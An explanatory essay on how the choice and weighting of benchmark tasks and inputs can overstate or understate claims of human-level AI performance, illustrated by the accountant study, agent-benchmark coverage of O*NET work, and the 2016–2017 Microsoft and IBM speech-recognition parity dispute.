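# How narrowing the task distribution inflates claims of human-level AI performance

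## What "matches humans" means and how the choice of tasks changes it

Companies, researchers and journalists have claimed that artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform at human level, meaning as well as people do, in reading, medical diagnosis, translation, programming and other activities. Such a claim normally rests on a test that compares the system's score on a set of tasks with a score that people obtained. The claimed activity is usually broader than the tasks in the test, and the difference can be large enough that a system that matches people on the test does worse than they do at the activity itself.

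In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had overtaken the human score on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight tests of English comprehension, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes the announcement as an example of how marketing copy presents test results. Even if the score is accurate, the tests cover less than "general AI" implies. Four were question answering, two tested whether one statement follows from another, one tested which sense of a word was meant, and one tested what a pronoun refers to.

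### Tasks, tests and people

Every activity has a task distribution, which is the range of tasks that can come up and how often each kind does. An accountant's includes many routine reconciliations and the occasional fraud. The claimed tasks are the ones a reader would take a claim to be about, so "matches accountants" covers the accountant's whole distribution. The tested tasks are the ones on which someone scored the system. Narrowing is any choice that makes the tested tasks a selective part of the claimed tasks.

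Researchers often compare systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) distinguish an abstract problem stated in words, such as image classification, from a concrete dataset with a metric, such as the ImageNet photographs scored by how often the system's top guess is right. They define a benchmark as a dataset and metric put forward as a sign of progress on the abstract problem. An abstract problem can also contain narrower ones. Telling dogs from cats is part of classifying animals, which is part of classifying images, so the same dataset can be presented as a test of a narrow problem or a very broad one.

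The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the tested tasks under stated conditions. Like a system's score, it changes with the mix of tasks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. Even with a baseline, whether a system "matches humans" depends on which people were tested. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, partly attribute contradictory headlines about AI and people to the benchmark's task distribution and the sample of humans used for comparison. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no canonical distribution of tasks on which to define "human level", because people's own competence reflects the narrow range of tasks they have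 adapted to.

Coverage is the share of the claimed tasks, weighted by how often they occur, that the tested tasks represent. Many published figures lack this weighting. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps examples from 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act step by step in software) onto O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and work activities. Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domains of work, but a domain counts as covered if it has even one example. Legal work receives 0.3% of the examples and management 1.4%, while most of the effort goes to computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) comes closer to a proper weighting, with tasks that represent between 70.1% and 95.2% of employment, depending on the skill. Employment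 is still a proxy, because it measures how many people hold a job and is weak evidence of how often each task in the job comes up.

AI can score high on questions that cover only a few of an occupation's work activities. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that AI scores 0.88 on the questions relevant to economists, but those questions touch only two of the ten work activities relevant to the occupation. This counts activities, not the time spent on them, so it doesn't show what share of an economist's week the 0.88 describes.

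### The arithmetic of a partial test

A system's performance on a task distribution is an average. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes it as the expected score over every instance of a task, with each instance weighted by its probability:

$$\Psi(\pi, M) = \int_{\mu \in M} p_M(\mu)\,\psi(\pi,\mu)\,d\mu$$

Here π is the system, M is the task (solving mazes, say), μ is a single instance (one maze), p_M(μ) is how likely that instance is to come up, and ψ(π,μ) is the system's expected score on it. The weights p_M(μ) can follow natural frequency, or an evaluator can raise them for instances that matter more. In practice, testers have only a list of instances and take the unweighted average of the scores. That average is a good estimate of Ψ only if the list resembles the distribution.

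Suppose it does not, because the tested tasks represent only a share c of the claimed tasks. Write A_t for the AI's accuracy on the tested part and A_r for its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$A = c\,A_t + (1-c)\,A_r$$

and the same formula, with H in place of A, gives the overall accuracy of people. Take an invented case in which coverage is 0.4, the AI gets 95% right on the tested part and 50% on the rest, and people get 90% right on both.

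| | Tested part (40%) | The rest (60%) | All claimed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% | 50% | 68% |
| People | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| AI minus people | +5 points | −40 points | −22 points |

The AI's overall score is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68. A press release based on the test would report a 5-point lead for the AI, even though it trails by 22 points across the tasks that readers have in mind.

The test has therefore inflated the AI's standing by 27 points, and a little algebra shows where they come from. Let g_t = A_t − H_t be the gap between AI and people on the tested part, and g_r = A_r − H_r the gap on the rest. The overall gap is c·g_t + (1 − c)·g_r. Subtract it from the gap on the test:

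$$g_t - \big[c\,g_t + (1-c)\,g_r\big] = (1-c)(g_t - g_r)$$

The inflation is the untested share multiplied by the difference between the two gaps. With the numbers in the table, this is 0.6 × (5 − (−40)) = 0.6 × 45 = 27. If either factor is zero, the test gives the right gap. In real cases A_r is usually unknown, but as an accuracy it must lie between 0 and 100%, which bounds the overall figure.

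### Whom narrowing flatters

By the formula, narrowing a test favors the AI only if the AI does better relative to people on the tested part than on the rest. Leaving out hard tasks is not enough, though people often suspect it is. Suppose the AI's scores stay as they are in the table, but people's score on the untested part drops to 45%. Overall, the AI still gets 68% and people now get 63%, so the AI leads by 5 points, the same as on the test. The lead is unchanged because the omitted tasks are much harder, but equally so for the AI and people.

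Narrowing the tasks can also exaggerate the human lead, when the AI does worse on the tested part than on the rest. Suppose the AI scores 80% on the tested part and 95% on the rest, people score 90% on both, and coverage is still 0.4. The AI is 10 points behind on the test, but it scores 89% over all the claimed tasks, which is only 1 point behind. A sceptic who quotes the test result therefore overstates the human lead by 9 points.

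The choice of tasks matters because AI systems are better at some tasks than others, relative to people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their capabilities "jagged": they match or exceed experts on a wide range of benchmarks, but their performance varies widely between tasks and contexts. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), six AI agents each designed machine-learning methods for six problems under two conditions, which makes 72 combinations. Ten of the 72 equalled or beat the best human-designed method, and eight of those ten were on one problem, GoEmotions, which involves labelling the emotions in short texts. A tester who had picked only GoEmotions would have reported human-level results in eight of 12 combinations, or two thirds. Over all six problems the rate is 14%, and on three of them it is zero.

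The proportion of easy and hard tasks can decide a ranking even when the test includes every kind of task. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) compares two small language models on a benchmark of formatting instructions. Llama 2 scores 88% on the easy questions to Mistral's 80%, but 36% on the hard ones to Mistral's 45%. Those scores imply that Llama 2 ranks higher overall only if easy questions make up more than about 53% of the test. Both models are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any two test-takers, including a machine and a person.

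There is some reason to expect that benchmarks usually test the tasks where AI is strong. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders favour work with instructions that are easy to write down and results that are easy to check. They also note that benchmarks shape the tasks on which developers train agents. These points suggest, but don't establish, that systems get the most practice on the kinds of task that are tested most. However, test conditions can easily make systems look weaker than they are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which scores kept rising as the model used more tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), up to 50 million. A test that allows few tokens therefore shows only what the model can do in a short attempt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that human participants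 may get instructions and practice trials before a test while models get neither, and that a model may fail because it doesn't answer in the required format, even when the probabilities it assigns to possible answers show that it has the relevant competence.

Narrowing takes three forms. Testers can restrict the inputs, for example to typed English or sharp photographs. They can choose the scenarios that the system faces, such as dry roads in daylight for an automated car. They can also remove failures by dropping runs, questions or cases before computing the score, either through an exclusion rule or by leaving out cases that the system declined to answer. Removing failures most clearly favours the AI. If testers drop cases because the system did badly on them, but don't do the same for people, the AI will almost certainly compare better with people on the remaining cases.

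### When a narrow test is enough

A narrow test is legitimate when the claim is equally narrow. In the formula, c is then 1 and the inflation disappears. Testing the claim that a system "matches people at telling whether an English film review is favourable" requires only a good sample of English film reviews. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats parity in a single domain, such as translation or summarising, as direct evidence of a specialised competence under well-defined conditions. This seems right, and such competences can be very valuable.

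Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Measurement to Meaning* by comparing two claims based on a system's high accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The first is that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and the second is that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. They find the first claim reasonable because the two kinds of problem share techniques. This gives the olympiad too much credit, since it sets pre-university mathematics, but the first claim is still easier to support than the second. The second goes much further beyond what was tested, so it needs other evidence. They also warn against dismissing the score because it fails to establish the broader claim.

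*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that performance is only as general as the task set, which is chosen by the party making the claim. It rightly adds that having one party write both the claim and the test is a governance problem, and that the result may still be true.

### External and construct validity

AI evaluators have borrowed the term "external validity" from education and psychology, where researchers have argued for decades about what can be concluded from a test score. A result has external validity if it carries over beyond the study that produced it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) follows an older textbook scheme and divides external validity into persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. For a claim of human-level performance, the most pressing question is whether the result carries over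 to other tasks.

A benchmark can share a label with a job without testing everything the job requires, and the shared label makes this easy to miss. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a benchmark that contains "legal tasks" and a firm that performs "legal tasks". A good score is equally consistent with "general legal reasoning" and with "answering legal questions about a supplied text". Both descriptions predict success on every item in the test, but they predict different results when a client wants a memo that requires finding current authorities, comparing them and citing them. Only tasks like the memo, where the predictions differ, can show which description is right, so adding more items of the same kind to the test would not help.

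Test results can also mean different things for different kinds of test-takers. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on people. The dog scores zero, largely because it cannot read, so the score doesn't measure how intelligent dogs are. Critics of AI can misread test results this way as easily as enthusiasts can.

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon, such as "reasoning". Burden gives the example of HELM, a large suite of language-model benchmarks whose original version tested "sentiment analysis" on a single dataset of English film reviews. Burden imagines a system that cannot read sentiment at all, but identifies the film, looks up its average rating online, and answers "positive" if the rating is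 high. This system might do quite well on the film reviews, but it would have no rating to look up for a complaint to a landlord.

A system that succeeds by a route peculiar to the tested tasks will have a high A_t and a low A_r, so weak construct validity is one reason the two gaps differ. The boundary between construct validity and external validity is not settled. Burden treats external validity as part of construct validity, whereas Raji and colleagues describe construct validity as an external validity issue.

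### Whether a dataset can stand for a general ability

Raji and colleagues take the point about construct validity further and argue that no benchmark can cover a general ability such as "language understanding" or "visual understanding". They compare these benchmarks to the museum in the 1974 Sesame Street book that gave their paper its title. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but when the monster Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outside. Any dataset is likewise finite and comes from particular people, places and purposes, while a general ability is unbounded. Understanding language, for example, draws on open-ended knowledge of the world.

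Raji and colleagues' evidence concerns how benchmark tasks and data are chosen. The developers of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward formats and whether existing systems still had room to improve. No theory of linguistic skill guided the choice. ImageNet's developers took its categories from a dictionary-like database built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Raji and colleagues do not think a bigger collection would solve this, because it still could not cover everything in the world. They want benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and other methods, such as systematic error analysis, for anything broader.

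This objection is more serious than saying that coverage, c in the formula, is low. Coverage is a share of a defined set of tasks, so if nobody can say which tasks make up "general intelligence", or how often each occurs, c has no value and adding test items won't raise it.

There are two good replies. Burden agrees that no dataset can include everything but argues that it doesn't have to. If evaluators work out which features of a task make it hard for a system, they can predict its performance on tasks they never ran, just as an engineer can assess a bridge without driving every possible lorry over it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the field has many mathematics benchmarks, so their separate flaws should partly cancel. Kearns fitted a statistical model to scores from a public leaderboard, extracted a few underlying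 capabilities, and used them to predict results on held-out tests more accurately than an existing method did. This is evidence that scores can predict performance on other tests, but the held-out tests were also text benchmarks. A claim about a whole profession needs evidence from tasks that are less like the benchmarks.

A finite sample can also represent a very large population if someone defines the population and samples it fairly. The argument of Raji and colleagues is therefore strongest against benchmarks of undefined abilities and much weaker against benchmarks of a defined activity. Benchmark builders seldom sample this way. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined space of tasks. At least part of the sampling was targeted in 55.2%, meaning that the builders defined a space of tasks and deliberately picked items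 from it. Targeted sampling can secure variety, but it does not by itself reproduce how often each kind of task occurs.

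## Writing out the claim and the tasks behind it

Few benchmarks are a fair sample of a defined activity, so readers who want to check a human-level claim usually have to define the activity themselves. They need a record of what the system did in the test and a description of the activity named in the headline that is detailed enough to compare with that record.

### Recording the test

A reader can build the record in eight steps:

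1. Trace the headline to the document that reports the test. Headlines often drop qualifications that the original contains.
2. Name the system, with its version and the tools it could use.
3. List the tasks and find out how the testers chose them, for example at random from a larger set, or because earlier models had failed on them.
4. Note the conditions, such as time limits, spending caps, the files supplied and whether anyone could ask for help.
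5. Find out what the graders checked and how they gave partial credit.
6. Describe the people: how many there were, how experienced they were and how the testers recruited them.
7. Count the attempts, and check whether the score is an average, the best attempt or the share of tasks completed every time.
8. Write the activity named in the headline beside all this, and list the parts of it that no task touched.

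The grading step is easy to get wrong, because a task can require much more than the grader checks. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, recommend recording the required work separately from what the score evaluates. In 13 of the 25 public tasks they audited from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, a submission could alter content from the source data and still pass every test. One APEX-SWE task requires a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original list. Passing these tests shows only that a system can upload a file, which is less than the task requires.

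The number of attempts can matter just as much. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran nine models eight times on each of 160 bookkeeping tasks. The leader, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. It completed 20.1% of the tasks perfectly at least once in eight attempts, but only 1.9% perfectly every time. All three figures are accurate, and a headline writer could report any of them as the model's score.

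### Twelve accountants and four tasks

In October 2026 the company Mercor published a comparison of accountants and AI models, which Barton (2026) describes in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*. Mercor's headline is "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants". The page title, shown in browser tabs, is even broader and says that frontier models outscore CPAs (certified public accountants, who hold a US licence). The text makes a narrower claim, about "medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks", and is the only one of the three to specify the kind of task the models did.

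| Step | Entry for the accountant study |
|---|---|
| System | Claude Opus 5. Other recent frontier models scored at or near 100%, but some cheaper models scored below the accountants. |
| Tasks | Four month-end-close scenarios, simplified from tasks in APEX-Accounting |
| Conditions | A company's working files to search, with no colleagues to ask and no earlier experience of the company |
| Grading | A list of criteria, applied to a table of results |
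| People | 12 licensed CPAs with an average of about five and a half years' experience, working without AI |
| Attempts | 20 by Claude Opus 5 |
| Result | Claude scored 100% on every attempt; the accountants averaged about 37% |

On these tasks the AI's lead is very large. The best accountant scored about 90% and the worst scored zero. Most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, while Claude finished every attempt in under ten minutes. The headline understates the result in one respect, since a reader might take "junior accountants" to mean recent graduates.

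Twenty perfect attempts are good evidence about these four scenarios but much weaker evidence about others, because repeating a task only shows how consistent the model is on that task. Suppose the four were a random sample of month-end-close tasks, and that Claude can reliably complete a share p of all such tasks. The chance of drawing four that it can complete is p⁴, which is above 5% whenever p is above about 0.47. So by the usual 95% standard, the result does not rule out that Claude cannot reliably complete half of all such tasks.

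Most of an accountant's job is less like the test. Barton says the scenarios tested the skills at which models do best: attention to detail, searching through files and following instructions closely. They did not test client communication, asking the right questions or building up unwritten knowledge of a company by working there. The accountants also had no coworkers to consult and no accumulated context, which made the tasks harder for them than similar work in an office.

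Taking away colleagues and context probably lowered the human score on the tested part, H_t. Client communication belongs to the untested part, where the study measured neither the AI nor people. A reasonable guess is that the AI's lead is smaller there, or that people are ahead, but the study doesn't show by how much. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reach a similar view of three other benchmarks of professional work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to track real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions.

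### When tasks built to stump models stump people

Task writers originally designed the accounting tasks to make AI models fail. They added realistic but hard-to-spot requirements, and these compounded. Suppose a scenario asks for ten figures and nine of them depend on one accrual (an expense the company owes but has not yet paid). An accountant who misses the accrual gets nine figures wrong and scores 10%, though a supervisor could correct the mistake in a minute. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, so an average of 37% did not surprise them.

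Choosing tasks because models fail on them would normally make AI look worse than it is. Here people also fell for the traps, and still did after the best models had learned to avoid them. Barton sees this as a general trend. Some benchmark tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, so one person could not complete them without similar time and help.

The full APEX-Accounting benchmark makes AI look much weaker than the October headline does. Its builders started with 599 candidate tasks, on which frontier models scored consistently high, and kept the simulated companies on which three such models did worst. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58% of the remaining tasks were never fully solved by any model. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the top score has since reached 71.5%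 on a version with 100 tasks, but still concludes that frontier agents "cannot yet reliably close the books". A sceptic who quoted these results as a measure of month-end work in general would understate how well AI does, because the builders deliberately kept the hardest companies.

People have also done far better than 37% on the harder benchmark. To check its quality, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of the tasks to independent experts who had not seen them before and had only the prompt and the company's files. The experts' answers differed from the answer key on 3 of 276 criteria. The check was meant to find faulty tasks, so it is not a proper human baseline. But it suggests that 37%, the score of 12 people working under the study's conditions, is not the limit of what accountants can do with such files.

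The low human score also widens the cost gap. Barton puts the cost of each criterion met at $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for the accountants, a ratio of 49. On this measure, every mistake raises the cost of the correct answers. If the accountants had met every criterion in the same time, their cost would have been roughly 0.37 × $10.35, or $3.80, and the ratio about 18. This is still a large saving, but nearly two thirds of the original ratio came from accuracy, which the comparison of scores had already counted in the AI's favour.

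The record should also include who ran the test. Mercor supplies human experts to AI developers and licenses ready-made datasets with more than 50,000 tasks. It therefore has a commercial interest in how people see AI evaluation, but the direction of any bias is hard to guess, since impressive results promote AI and failures suggest a need for more expert-written tasks. Barton states the main limitations near the top of the article and says that Mercor considered not publishing for fear of misinterpretation.

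### Describing the claimed tasks

The last step requires a list of what the named activity involves. For an occupation, O\*NET is a convenient place to start because it breaks each job into tasks. An O\*NET task is a category of work, such as preparing adjusting journal entries, whereas a benchmark task is a single problem to solve. Lawyers have 22 O\*NET tasks, including drafting legal documents, advising clients, presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants. A test of contract drafting covers part of drafting legal documents and none of the other three.

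Marking which O\*NET tasks a test represents gives a share of categories. Turning it into coverage requires knowing how often each one comes up, and a worker's time is often the more useful weight. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, calculate the share of working time that goes to task t as

$$s_t = \frac{f_t\,d_t}{\sum_k f_k\,d_k}$$

where f_t is how often the task comes up, d_t is how long it takes each time, and the sum runs over all the tasks in the job. Five half-hour meetings in a 40-hour week take up 2.5 hours, or about 6% of the time.

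O\*NET asks workers how often they do each task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore asked a language model which task takes longer for many pairs of tasks, then solved for durations that fit the answers and add up to a normal working day. They compared their estimates with data from workers in several occupations. The estimates still depend partly on a model's judgement, but they are better than treating all tasks alike.

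The way tasks are weighted can greatly change a job's estimated exposure to AI. An earlier method, which counted main tasks fully and supplementary ones at half weight, found that language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records. These tasks take up only an estimated 16% of the therapist's time. Across the economy, weighting by time replaced 11 of the 25 occupations that the earlier method had ranked as most exposed. By this measure, most occupations were less exposed than the task counts implied, but the most exposed ones were more so.

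Anyone could apply this to the accountant study by matching the four scenarios to O\*NET's tasks for accountants and adding up the time shares. The total would be an upper limit on coverage, because four scenarios cannot represent every kind of reconciliation an accountant does. Kern and colleagues list tax, audit, consolidation, external reporting and work in several currencies among the things that even the full benchmark doesn't test. It also doesn't test how agents respond when they need clarification, because the builders removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask a question.

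### What the published coverage counts mean

Researchers can also use O\*NET to examine how much of the economy benchmarks test as a whole. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks, and used GPT-5 to label a sample of 10,288 with the job families and skills involved. Programming dominates, although its job family has only 7.6% of US employment by their count. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) cite the same research as showing that programming gets 39.7% of benchmarking effort and has 3.5% of jobs. Their employment figure is about half the first, but by either figure programming's share of benchmarking is much larger than its share of employment.

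The project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, states that benchmarks focus on programming "while 92.4% of human employment lies elsewhere". This is correct but easy to misread, because 92.4% is the share of jobs outside the most heavily tested field, and benchmarks do test some of the work in those jobs.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses finer categories and a stricter rule. A language model matched prompts from 29 benchmarks to O\*NET tasks, and a task counts as covered if it has at least five prompts. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor used time shares from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues to estimate that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

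| Unit counted | Benchmarks included | Rule for counting a unit | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills (41) | 43 | One example | 85.4% |
| Job families (23) | 43 | One example | 56.5% |
| Occupations (923) | 29 | One O\*NET task with five prompts | 22.5% |
| O\*NET tasks (18,797) | 29 | Five prompts | 4.9% |
| Working hours | 29 | Hours on tasks with more than a little coverage | About 10% |

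One could quote 85.4% to argue that benchmarks cover most work, or 4.9% to argue that they cover little of it. The first three rows are generous because one example or one task stands for a whole category. For example, Wang and colleagues find that only 0.3% of examples fall in law, yet five of the seven legal occupations count as covered on the Mercor map. The two projects include different benchmarks, but the results could both be right even for a single collection, since a small share of a large number of prompts can still include five prompts for one task in each occupation.

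The estimate based on working hours comes closest to coverage as defined here, but it has the weaknesses of the steps before it. The five-prompt threshold is arbitrary. A task with four prompts doesn't count at all, while one with five counts as fully covered, even if it is as varied as advising clients on lawsuits and business deals. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks per job family and left out those that frontier models had saturated, which removes tests of the work AI does best. The company acknowledges that any incomplete list of benchmarks will make coverage look too low, by an amount that is hard to bound.

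Labelling with a language model adds its own errors. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5's labels agreed with human judgement about 90% of the time. The main text describes a check by two people on 90 examples, while an appendix describes three people and 20 examples from each benchmark, so it is unclear which check produced the figure. A 10% error rate hardly matters for programming, but it could matter a lot for rare categories. Law's 0.3% is about 60 of the 19,179 labelled examples. If just 1% of the others were also law and GPT-5 had missed them, the true number would be about four times as high. Mercor also had human experts check its labels, but only on its own benchmarks.

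Wide coverage of work categories is also weak evidence that a benchmark's tests resemble the work, because thin tests make wide coverage easier. Wan and colleagues generated questions for all 2,087 of O\*NET's detailed work activities, which span every occupation. Each question is a single prompt for a chatbot, and many were written by a language model playing the part of a worker. The researchers concede that the public examples from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, are of higher quality and closer to what workers deliver, though GDPval includes fewer than 5% of occupations.

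### Choosing a reference distribution

All these counts assume that O\*NET, or the US economy, is the right comparison for benchmarks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for the best models, so a benchmark that tracks those models should concentrate on the fields where they will matter most. Despite its name, their GDPx benchmark omits government and real estate. Its 206 tasks come from 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading.

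This is a sensible way to find out which frontier model is best at difficult technical work, but a poor basis for saying how AI compares with people at work in general, because Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect AI to be valuable. That selection doesn't guarantee high scores, and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, gets only 19.3%. Even within the 11 fields, no single mix is obviously right. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that drops cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters sometimes block the models, and gives partial credit in law and finance. They say one could argue that either ranking is the correct one.

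Other benchmarks choose tasks based on other values. *JobBench* (2026) selects tasks that workers say they would like to delegate, which reflect what people want from AI much better than how they spend their day. Economists who combine tasks into occupations have weighted the tasks by importance, frequency or time, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found no consensus on which to use. Barbers, for example, rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as highly important, but presumably spend much longer cutting hair.

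An invented economy with two occupations shows how much the weights can change a result. It has 80 clerks earning $40,000 each and 20 managers earning $160,000 each. An AI system matches people on 8 of the clerks' 10 tasks and 6 of the managers' 30.

| Weight | Clerks' share of the weight | Managers' share of the weight | Work on which AI matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 80% | 20% | 68% |
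| Wages | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks | 25% | 75% | 35% |

The system's abilities are the same in every row. Using correct figures, an enthusiast could say that AI matches people at two thirds of work, and a sceptic could say that it fails to match them at two thirds.

No reference distribution is neutral, but the claim usually narrows the choice. "Matches accountants" is a claim about what accountants do, so the time they spend on each task is a natural weight, and the fields where frontier AI is most profitable are irrelevant. For a claim about payroll savings, tasks should be weighted by wages. For a claim that a firm can leave the system unsupervised, rare but expensive mistakes should get extra weight. If several weightings are reasonable, it is best to try them all. A conclusion that changes between them, as in the table, should be reported with its weights.

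## Checking which inputs were left out

A test can cover exactly the task in the headline and still be selective, because some inputs to a task are harder than others. Speech is harder to transcribe when someone is talking over a friend in a car than when they are reading aloud in a studio. Testers often choose inputs that are clean, similar to the system's training data, or already collected for another purpose. These inputs usually raise the system's score, but they favour it over people only if people's scores would have dropped less than the system's on the inputs left out.

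For speech recognition, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, measured how much clean recordings can matter. They played read English sentences to 20 people, with and without background noise, and ran several speech recognisers on the same recordings. The standard measure in the field is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of words the transcriber replaced with a wrong one, D the number left out, I the number wrongly inserted, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The table shows word accuracy, which is 100% minus the error rate.

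| | Clean recordings | Noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |

A tester using only the clean recordings could have announced human parity for two older recognisers, QuartzNet and wav2vec2, but in noise QuartzNet trailed people by 27 points and wav2vec2 by 15. The other two models, whose training data included large amounts of noisy speech, beat people by 2 to 3 points on clean recordings and about 9 in noise, so the clean test understated their lead. The listeners came from varied backgrounds, and professional transcribers might have done better.

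Most studies have no such comparison, but their descriptions of the data still help. The data source shows who produced the inputs, with what equipment and for what purpose. The inclusion criteria show which inputs the testers kept, and phrases like "native speakers" or "images of adequate quality" mean they dropped the rest. When an eye-screening system itself rejects a photograph, excluding that photograph is closer to removing a failure. Results by subgroup show whether the score depends on the kind of input, in which case a different mix of inputs would have produced a different overall score.

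### Microsoft and the telephone calls

In October 2016, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, said "We've reached human parity," according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s Speech Recognition Tech Achieves Human Parity--Sort Of*. The claim was about a well-known test of transcribing recorded telephone conversations. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes the test as having two parts: Switchboard, in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The two parts together last less than four hours.

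To get a human baseline, the researchers added the recordings to a transcription company's weekly work without mentioning the experiment. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. This baseline is a realistic measure of commercial transcription, but more careful transcribers can do better.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) suspected as much in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. They worked at IBM, which was developing a rival system, and had the transcription company Appen measure human performance again. Three people transcribed the calls independently, listening to each several times, and a fourth checked their work.

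| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's human transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2017 | 5.1% | No result given |

On Switchboard, whether the machines did better than people depends on which transcribers they are compared with. IBM's three transcribers had error rates between 5.3% and 6.1% before the check, and both companies' 2016–2017 scores fall in or near that range. The choice of transcribers matters even more on CallHome, where both machines had slightly lower error rates than Microsoft's transcribers but clearly higher ones than all three of IBM's, the weakest of whom had an error rate of 8.7% before the check. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard but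 "a distant dream" on CallHome.

Two of the Microsoft researchers, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), replied in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that IBM's transcribers could hear whole conversations, whereas Microsoft's had only the short segments that the machine received. IBM had also picked its best transcriber by their score on the test itself. Microsoft's conditions match the machine's more closely, but anyone who needs a transcript of a call normally has the whole call, so IBM's conditions are closer to the activity in the headline.

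IBM's researchers had two explanations for the machines' trouble with CallHome. One was that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appeared in the training recordings. The other was that nearly all the training data was Switchboard-style conversation. IBM's training set had about 1,960 hours of it and 15 hours of CallHome.

Stolcke and Droppo tested whether Microsoft's system benefited from having heard some of the test speakers in training. Its error rate was 5.9% on those speakers and 7.5% on the four others. Human transcribers, who had no such training, showed a similar gap, with 6.0% and 7.7% on the same speakers, so the four were apparently harder to understand. There were too few speakers to rule out a small benefit from familiarity, but without the human scores it would have been easy to attribute the system's whole gap to it. The explanation about conversational style passes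 this check.

In August 2017, Microsoft announced that it had matched IBM's tougher human score. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) report the error rate of 5.1%, but they tested the system only on Switchboard, which was half of the original test. IBM had found people far ahead on the other half. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s speech recognition systems achieve parity with humans* (2017) still reported that the technology could recognise speech "just as well as humans can".

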